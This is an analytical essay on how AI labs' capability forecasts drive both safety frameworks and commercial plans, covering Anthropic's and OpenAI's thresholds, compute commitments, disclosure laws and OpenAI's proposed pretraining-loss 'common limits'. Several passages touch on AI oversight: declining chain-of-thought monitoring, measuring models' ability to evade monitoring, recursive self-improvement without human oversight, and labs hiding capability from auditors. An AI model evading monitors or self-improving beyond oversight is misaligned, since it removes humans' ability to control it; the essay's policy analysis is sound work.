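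The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for speedup from AI. An Anthropic employee survey gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. The top of the range in a METR study was 1.2, which would push it back to about May 2029. Lifland and colleagues think employees probably overestimate their own speedup, and METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

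The other new method uses revenue as evidence about a safety risk. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship, guess how much revenue a company would have when coding is fully automated, and work out when the index will reach the matching level.

Revenue has an advantage over an employee survey because customers pay for what they find useful and a company can't easily invent their payments. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. If a lab moved compute from research to sales, automation would look closer, though the move might delay it. Automation would look further away if the lab kept its best model for its own researchers, just when the risk was growing fastest. If investors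 then used the resulting forecast to decide how much to put into the lab, its revenue would help justify investment that raised its revenue further.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all of them and, as the forecasters admit, might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed his views. By November the August forecasts were out of date. After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

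### How much error each use can bear

An average error of 2 percentage points, as in the Apple tests, hardly matters to a company deciding whether to sell a coding assistant, but it can matter a great deal for an ability the model rarely shows. If a lab forecasts that its model will succeed at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts and the true rate is 3%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than the 63% implied by the forecast. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

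A lab can allow for forecast errors by using a buffer, starting safeguards before the forecast reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% score and forecast errors are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, like the typical error of the Elo method. To keep the chance of crossing the threshold unprepared below 5%, the lab needs a buffer of about 16 points and has to start preparing at a forecast of 34%. On Cybench, the trend forecast was 16 points too low and the survey was 20 points too low. A buffer based on past errors would have barely covered the trend forecast's error and would not have covered the survey's, probably because the past errors came from tests of written questions, not agent tasks. A lab would need a larger buffer for a kind of ability it has never forecast before, which would delay products and leave safeguards idle.

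Ranges let finance and safety staff use different parts of the same forecast. In August, the three AI Futures forecasters' medians for automated coding ran from November 2027 to January 2030, a spread of more than two years. Their 10th percentiles, which indicate when a cautious safety team should be ready, fell within five months of each other, between January and June 2027. Such ranges are useful only if outcomes fall inside them as often as predicted, and the Apple study, for example, reports average errors without calibrated ranges.

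Frequent retesting shortens the period that a forecast has to cover. It would have caught the change in mathematics scores, and it gives forecasters more outcomes to learn from. But a test result with an interval of 5 to 66 hours can't show whether a model has crossed a 24-hour threshold, and a lab that needs six months to improve its security has to start before a test shows that the improvement is needed. Retesting is therefore most useful for adjusting a buffer, which has to cover at least the time it takes to build safeguards.

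With a buffer, forecasters may also be tempted to shade different forecasts downward: in the example, those just above 34% instead of those just above 50%. Labs could reduce this problem by setting the buffer's size before anyone makes the forecast, and by retesting often enough that a forecaster who shades the number soon has to explain why the result differed.

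## Company documents: forecasts in safety policies and in business plans

A buffer helps only if someone at the lab has to act when a forecast reaches it. In their safety frameworks, labs mostly promise to act on test results rather than forecasts. The forecasts behind large financial commitments appear mainly in what labs tell investors and suppliers.

### What sets the safeguards in motion

Amazon's framework has the simplest rule. The development team applies safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. This requires no forecast but leaves the team no time to prepare, so it works only if the safeguards already exist or the company is willing to hold the model back.

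In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to tighten security if a model reached a high level of risk or if OpenAI forecast that it would. Version 2, from April 2025, mostly depends on what a model can already do. As METR's comparison of the policies shows, a model that crosses a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. In practice, the security requirement still depends on a forecast, because OpenAI can't protect a model throughout development unless it expects the model to cross the threshold.

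Google DeepMind and Microsoft look for early signs of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework describes early-warning tests with an alert level meant to flag any model that might cross a threshold before the next round of tests. To choose that level, staff have to forecast how much the models will improve in the meantime. Microsoft uses general benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering as leading indicators, and tests a model more deeply if it does well on them. Magic, a small company that makes coding models, promised to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. These early signs are easy to collect, but they are useful only if dangerous abilities rise along with general ones.

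Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) asked staff for informal forecasts of whether more training and better elicitation would change a model's results before the next full assessment. It did not ask for probabilities or for anyone to score the forecasts later. Anthropic (2026) replaced it in February with Version 3.0, which adds a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. When a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic promises only to pursue the relevant roadmap goals, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This promise is much looser, and whether it gives enough protection depends on how closely the roadmap's dates match when models become able to automate AI research.

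European regulators have asked for forecasts more directly. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

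METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, has much fuller provisions. A company that adopted it would use scaling laws to estimate how much compute would take its models past each threshold. Staff would regularly send the chief executive forecasts of when that might happen, and discuss them with an outside auditor every three to six months. Before training a much larger model, the company would need a third party to approve a written case that the model would not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. The template leaves the thresholds and the forecasting team's name blank, so it is evidence only that such rules are easy to write.

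### When a lab has to test again

Several frameworks have used effective compute to decide when the next tests are due. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better methods, so a training method that gets the same result from half the compute doubles it. METR's template requires a new assessment when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. The six-month rule accounts for post-training, which can improve a model without another large training run.

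| Policy | When new tests were due | What became of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first framework (2023) | Effective compute doubles | Version 2 ties tests to planned releases instead |
| Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) | Effective compute rises sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress accumulate | Later versions promise regular tests with alert levels |
| Anthropic's Version 2.2 (2025) | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of post-training improvements accumulate | Version 3.0 replaced it, with risk reports due every three to six months |
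| Naver's framework (2024) | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Still current in December 2025 |
| Microsoft's framework (2025) | At least every six months | Still current in December 2025 |

The more compute grows between tests, the bigger the buffer a lab needs. In the earlier example of a model that finds security flaws, safeguards were due at 50% accuracy, and each tenfold increase in compute added 1 to the capability measure. A fourfold increase adds about 0.6, which is enough to take a model from 29% to 50%. A lab that retests after every fourfold increase therefore has to set its alert level at 29% or lower. The limit would be 39% if it retested after every doubling, and 24% if it retested after every sixfold increase. These levels leave no time to build the safeguards, so a lab that needs months to build them has to set its alert level even lower.

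Compute rules are hard for outsiders to enforce because the lab itself estimates how much its new methods add to effective compute, and an outsider can't easily check whether the total has risen 3.8 times or 4.2 times. A calendar rule is easy to check, but it gets weaker when progress speeds up. If models now improve twice as fast as they did when the lab wrote the rule, they change as much in six months as they used to in a year.

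### Who makes the forecast and who approves it

Most frameworks are clearer about who makes the final decision than about who makes the forecast. OpenAI's first framework made the company's Preparedness team responsible for forecasting. Under Version 2, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or an appointee decides. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance decide. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy.

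A chief executive is also responsible for the product plan, the compute order and the promises to investors. At Anthropic, Amodei is also a director and one of the seven co-founders who control the most powerful class of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes one check on this power, a trust that can elect and remove a majority of the board and whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it elects can overrule a bad plan, but they depend on executives for the forecasts behind it unless they commission their own.

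*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked for independent checks of this kind in twelve companies' frameworks. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

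Only four of the twelve companies scored above zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, including Anthropic at 75%. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release.

The study has no separate score for forecasting. The closest criteria measure whether a company looks for risks it hasn't thought of, says how much risk it will accept, and specifies its safeguards before it needs them. Most companies scored close to zero on the first of these, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, a forecast is much harder to use, because a safety team can choose between the 10th percentile and the median only if it knows how bad it would be to be late. None of the frameworks made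 this clear.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and companies may do better or worse in practice. Some of the scoring was subjective, and Anthropic has since replaced the top-scoring policy. Still, vague promises matter more now that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to "consider" something.

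### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's business documents contain much larger and firmer commitments, although newspapers and commentators reported several different totals. The October prospectus left the overall figure blank, so readers added up the parts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted cloud contracts first and then added chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company published its own total in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company raised that total eight days later.

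| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150 billion starting in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts and chip leases | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | A commentator's estimate from the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | Company total for purchases and leases, 2 November | Rijo |
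| $900.9 billion | Company total for purchases and leases, 10 November | EconoTimes |

The company's own totals are the best to use. Part of the gap probably comes from timing, since the accounts in the October filing stopped at the end of June and the November total includes deals signed after September. Only about $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor note from AdValorem, reports that about $213.8 billion of the earlier total is for deals that Anthropic can cancel or that depend on conditions.

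These orders could be read as Anthropic's real forecast, just as the interest rates charged by the banks in Section 3 revealed what the banks believed. Spending $451.6 billion over four and a quarter years comes to about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Willison (2026). At that ratio, $106 billion of compute a year would correspond to average revenue of roughly $181 billion a year. That is about 2.7 times the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, based on revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter.

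This is a lot of money but not much growth by Anthropic's recent standards, because third-quarter revenue was already twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Amodei explained such caution at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, where he described planning around a slow-growth case near the 10th percentile so that the company could pay its bills even if demand disappointed. By the quantile rule, that makes sense if having one unit of compute too many costs the company about nine times as much as having one too few.

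The compute order is a deliberately low estimate of demand, so a safety team that took it as the company's best guess would prepare too late. The safety team in section 2's example also planned for a 10th percentile, but of the arrival date, which means unusually fast progress, whereas Amodei's 10th percentile means unusually slow growth. The two teams could therefore plan for opposite outcomes even if they had the same beliefs.

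Caution about long-term compute contracts also costs money. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. It cited this spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme as the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

### Customers who can leave, and AI that builds AI

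Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and it has been offering discounts to customers who commit to fixed spending over several years. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it had to expand revenue rapidly to pay for the compute, and that it expected growth to slow.

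This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its models ahead, since customers who can leave at any time will probably compare them with every new rival. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This work was already well advanced by June, when Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The announcement Fortune covered also called for an industry-wide pause in AI development.

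In a November presentation to investors, Anthropic explained the plan in terms of effective compute. Tom Brown, a co-founder, described "compute multipliers", improvements that let the company train an equally good model with less hardware. With a 4x multiplier, a training run that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25, or the company can keep using 100 units and get a model that would previously have needed 400. Brown expected Claude to find such multipliers entirely by itself one day, which would make them arrive faster and faster.

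Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy required a new safety assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. The safety team would have treated the researchers' figure for that rise as a reason to test, and the finance team would have treated the same figure as a competitive advantage. The current policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic has since clarified the wording because it could mean either faster progress in AI overall or more productive researchers. In its November filing, the company warned that it might soon meet its policy's definition of accelerated progress. If Claude did find multipliers faster and faster, as Brown hoped, the success of Anthropic's business plan would take the company past the threshold.

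Investors did not seem put off. Ingram (2026) noted in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, on the first day of trading, that Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The price isn't evidence of whether investors believed the forecast about AI research, since they were also buying a company with fast-growing sales.

### OpenAI's research intern and its safety thresholds

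OpenAI has attached dates to the same kind of plan. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the latter could complete larger research projects on its own. Altman said that the company might fail completely at these goals, but that the public should know about them because their effects could be so large. In the same broadcast he put OpenAI's commitments for computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion.

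OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, meanwhile, has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement.

| Threshold in Version 2 | What a model has to do | What OpenAI has to do | Closest research goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet its High standard for security | Research intern, September 2026 |
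| Critical | Fully automate AI research, either as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Automated researcher, March 2028 |

An intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI could in principle reach its first goal without crossing the High threshold. But the threshold concerns the total help each researcher gets, and hundreds of thousands of GPUs could run many AI interns at once. A researcher with fifty of them may get more done than one with a single good engineer, depending on how well the work divides into small pieces and how long it takes to check.

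September 2026 has passed, but outsiders can't verify whether OpenAI met its goal because the company hadn't attached a test to it, such as a list of tasks, a success rate or a required speedup. The evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Naam's comparison, in which a week of benchmark work corresponded to about an hour of OpenAI's own work, suggests an intern that needs a lot of supervision. On the other hand, the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before, which may be partly because AI was helping with the research.

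The faster fall in loss also shows that the Critical threshold is open to dispute. The sevenfold speedup exceeds the fivefold one in the definition, but the definition concerns new generations of models, not loss, and the framework counts a speedup only if AI caused it. Some of the improvement may come from larger budgets and human ideas. To isolate AI's contribution, OpenAI would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

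The second goal is much closer to its threshold. A system that can do a researcher's whole job either fully automates AI research or comes close. If OpenAI reaches the goal in March 2028, its framework may require it to stop development just when it has the most to show investors. OpenAI could avoid the conflict by announcing the system as an automated researcher and saying in its safety report that it is not yet superhuman. Both statements could be true, just as ExxonMobil's two carbon costs could both be reasonable.

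Even if a company uses its terms honestly, its safety plan and its business plan need different dates. Suppose OpenAI thinks it has an even chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028 and a 10% chance by March 2027, and that the safeguards take a year to design and build. A safety team that plans for the 10th percentile would have had to start in March 2026, two years before the date on the roadmap. A team that used the public goal as its forecast would start in March 2027, with about a 10% chance that the researcher already existed.

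The goal may also change how people judge the result. Researchers whose job is to deliver an automated researcher have a reason to conclude that they have succeeded, while those who must keep development going have a reason to conclude that the Critical threshold is still some way off. If one group of executives is responsible for both, it will probably prefer tests that let it declare success and continue development.

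### One forecast or two

Lead time is the strongest reason to use one forecast for both purposes. Finance staff order compute so far ahead that they know early how large the next models are likely to be, and a safety team that works from the same plan knows this too. The team can also argue better for funding, because executives who have just told lenders that very powerful models are coming will find it awkward to tell the safety team that there is no hurry. A safety budget set at 1% of compute payments would give Anthropic's team $707 million from the company's $70.7 billion for the coming year, and it would grow automatically with each new order.

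Using the same forecast for business plans might also discourage a lab from biasing it. The Basel Committee hoped commercial use would have this effect on banks' risk estimates, but it did not prevent the bias in Germany.

Safety and business teams should have separate forecasts because errors harm them unequally and because writing a forecast for investors may make it useless to safety staff. Amodei's slow-growth case is sensible for buying compute but dangerous for scheduling security work. OpenAI's research goals may help motivate staff, but goals are poor estimates of when something will happen.

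A shared probability distribution would avoid most of these problems if the forecasters worked for neither the product team nor the safety team, and if each team recorded which percentile it used and why. The EU's code already allows a forecast in this form. But many executives would be reluctant to have one on file, because it would be strong evidence against a lab that quoted the high capability forecasts to investors and the low ones to regulators.

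## Disclosure: what labs publish about coming models

Labs that sign the EU's code have to give regulators a dated estimate of when their models will become more dangerous, even though executives may not want a probability distribution on file. The main US state laws don't require such a date. OpenAI and then Anthropic voluntarily published the most revealing figures to come from labs in late 2026.

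### What European and state law require

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to estimate when, as far as they can "reasonably foresee", a new model of theirs will first enter a higher tier of risk than any of their existing models has. A company can have a model for months before selling it, so the estimate should cover models that only its own staff use. But the company also defines the tiers. If it sets a higher threshold for the next tier, its estimated date becomes later even though its beliefs about the technology haven't changed.

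Regulators agree to treat information about a company's future plans as subject to change, so a missed date is not automatically a breach. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. EU confidentiality rules cover that copy, and the public may see only a summary without sensitive commercial information. Once its model is on the market, the company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months. The AI Office will have every version and could compare old estimates with what happened, though the code does not require anyone to do so.

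California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part, as ZwillGen explains. They must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't require developers to state in any of these documents when their next model will cross a threshold.

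Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted versions for at least five years. LexBlog notes that they may not make false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. An estimate of the next model's capabilities could easily count as a trade secret, so a developer that included one in its framework could probably withhold it from the public.

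Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a framework but not a capability forecast. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes to bring it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

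The European approach gives regulators more detail than a company would ever publish, and it keeps that detail from rivals. But investors can't compare the date a lab gives the AI Office with the date it gives them. In the theory of cheap talk, this comparison can keep a speaker honest with two audiences.

### Forecasts in a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time has to file a registration statement, such as Anthropic's Form S-1. If the company writes there that it expects its models to automate most of its research, that is a forward-looking statement under US securities law. A safe harbour that Congress created in 1995 protects such statements from private lawsuits if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. But the safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings,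 so a newly listed lab has less protection for the forecasts in its prospectus than for those it makes a year later.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a seriously misleading claim in a company's registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion isn't untrue just because it proves mistaken, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also protects forecasts made in good faith and on a reasonable basis.

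These rules make a lab's internal forecasts valuable evidence. If a prospectus suggested that automated research would arrive in 2027 while the lab's own forecasters had a median of 2030, an investor who lost money would want to see the internal forecast. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep numbers out of the prospectus and to present an expected capability as a risk. Anthropic presented one as a risk in November, when it warned that it might soon meet its policy's definition of accelerated progress. The warning is also good news for investors who hope that AI will speed up AI research.

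US courts have found it misleading for a company to warn that something may happen when the company knew it already had. A lab that kept warning that a model "may" cross a threshold after its own tests showed that it had would risk lawsuits from shareholders as well as action by its safety regulator.

### OpenAI's loss curve and the proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use this loss, which he calls log-perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

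Pachocki bases his argument on compression. A model that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it needs to record only the corrections to its predictions. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to do this on a vast amount of data, and that later training mainly puts that intelligence to use. If he is right, loss should track general ability even when older benchmarks are no longer very informative.

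GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70.

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, so a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, 0.76 to 47%, and 0.69 to 50%. These small differences multiply over a long text. For a typical piece of code 100 tokens long, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the exact text about e^15, or three million, times as much probability as the model with a loss of 0.91.

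Pachocki did not say what the new capabilities would be, and he wrote that developers might not yet be testing for them. The commentator Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. So a lab could use the curve to forecast its next model's loss while its safety team still did not know which dangers to test for.

Pachocki also expects the main ways of checking models to get worse as loss falls, including reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). He therefore proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on a new limit and milestone.

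Pachocki did not give a number for the first limit. If developers set it at 0.70, the edge of the range he described, they would in effect be using a capability forecast to set a threshold. They would be stopping because of what he thinks lies beyond that point, where nobody has tested a model.

### Is the break in the curve real?

In METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures for 13 models, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it. They left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit, but the graph shows it as a separate point.

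Suppose a lab's best model has a loss of 0.76 and its safety plan requires better monitoring at 0.69. The lab would reach that threshold in a little over five months at the newer rate, or in more than three years at the older one. The safety team has to decide why the rate changed before it can plan, and so do the finance staff estimating what next year's training runs will be worth.

Part of the answer could be how OpenAI measured the loss. Loss is an average over tokens, so it depends on how finely the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 240 each. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens and the other's cuts it into 400, their losses are 0.80 and 0.60. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

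OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss on each one. Without a correction, the graph would understate progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which could slightly flatten the early part of the curve. But GPT-4o came out almost two years before the break.

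The test set is a more serious worry. OpenAI tested on internal code kept out of training, and acknowledged having only a small amount of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One possible reason is that recent models have trained more heavily on code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break but can't rule it out.

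Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's concern. He measured the loss of open models, which anyone can download, on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all more recent than the models' training data. The three measures rose and fell together, and his results changed little depending on which one he used. This makes the choice of code look fairly harmless in general, but he couldn't run the same test on OpenAI's models because their base versions aren't public.

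The break may also be real without being the start of a new trend. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

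Pretraining does seem to have stood still for a long time. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, nearly three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. If the recent fall is mostly a catch-up, it should slow once OpenAI has used its backlog, but if AI is now speeding up the research, it should continue or get steeper. A few more models would help show which explanation is right, but at the current pace they may also take OpenAI into the range that worries Pachocki.

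General capability indices, including Epoch AI's, don't show the same break, which is another puzzle. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that can work through a problem at length will do better on benchmarks, but its loss won't reflect this. An index could therefore rise steadily if longer reasoning drove progress while loss stalled and better pretraining drove it when loss dropped. METR described the idea as a hypothesis and said the note had gone through less review than its usual reports.

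### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and Kaplan did so four days later, on 4 December. Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but the company measured it on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and shares its concern, writing that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, without human oversight. He values loss because it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. With such a forecast, a lab could learn that a planned model would exceed a limit before paying for the training run. Labs usually can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model.

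oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists his three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a lab can change the measured loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Third, a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

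Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet illustrate the first objection. They had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four OpenAI models illustrate it even more clearly.

| Model | Approximate loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below 0.90, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o1 and o3, both of which turned out to be more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Ben Lorica (2026) also notes the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

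Kaplan proposed that labs combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also said that it intended to share data with OpenAI and others. The extra measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but each depends on harder judgements. Two competent teams should get the same loss from the same model and text, but they could honestly disagree about how much AI has sped up a lab's research.

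### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted a linear formula to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers. Loss and date explained 90% of the variation in scores.

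Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If the same were true of the leading labs, a 10-point gain would take about 17 months with a limit on loss and nine months without one.

Ivanov calls this the most that a limit could achieve and is unsure whether his result applies to closed models. Labs that couldn't improve their base models would presumably move researchers and compute to post-training, which would then advance faster than it did in his data. The estimate also comes from only 19 models, and he left out one large model because it didn't fit on his machine.

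The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more worried about what labs would do while the limit holds. If a lab keeps inventing better training methods during that time, the capabilities of its models could jump most of the way back to the old trend when the limit rises or the lab breaks it. A competitor that never accepted the limit could also get the methods through theft or a leak. The forecasters would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well as training runs.

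They also think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then help build even smarter systems without anyone crossing the limit.

A lab normally wants good scores, but a lab close to a loss limit would want to game it by raising its model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but changes a lab might make for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time, are harder cases. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to recover any text-prediction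 ability the lab has hidden.

The three forecasters still support a limit on loss because it would gain some time and give the industry a standard it could improve. They want a third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki hadn't named one. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), the policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that loss is easy to manipulate and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. He would rather limit compute.

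### One number with three uses

Loss is the clearest example of a double-use number because the same measurement affects research budgets, competition and safety policy. Labs have to translate most of their other forecasts, such as those of task length and revenue, into other terms before using them for another purpose.

A new method that cuts a large model's predicted loss gives a lab reason to spend more on pretraining. Published figures can also influence spending at other labs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's graph as evidence that pretraining still brings gains and expects the big labs to keep investing in it. A rival considering moving its compute to reinforcement learning might draw the same conclusion.

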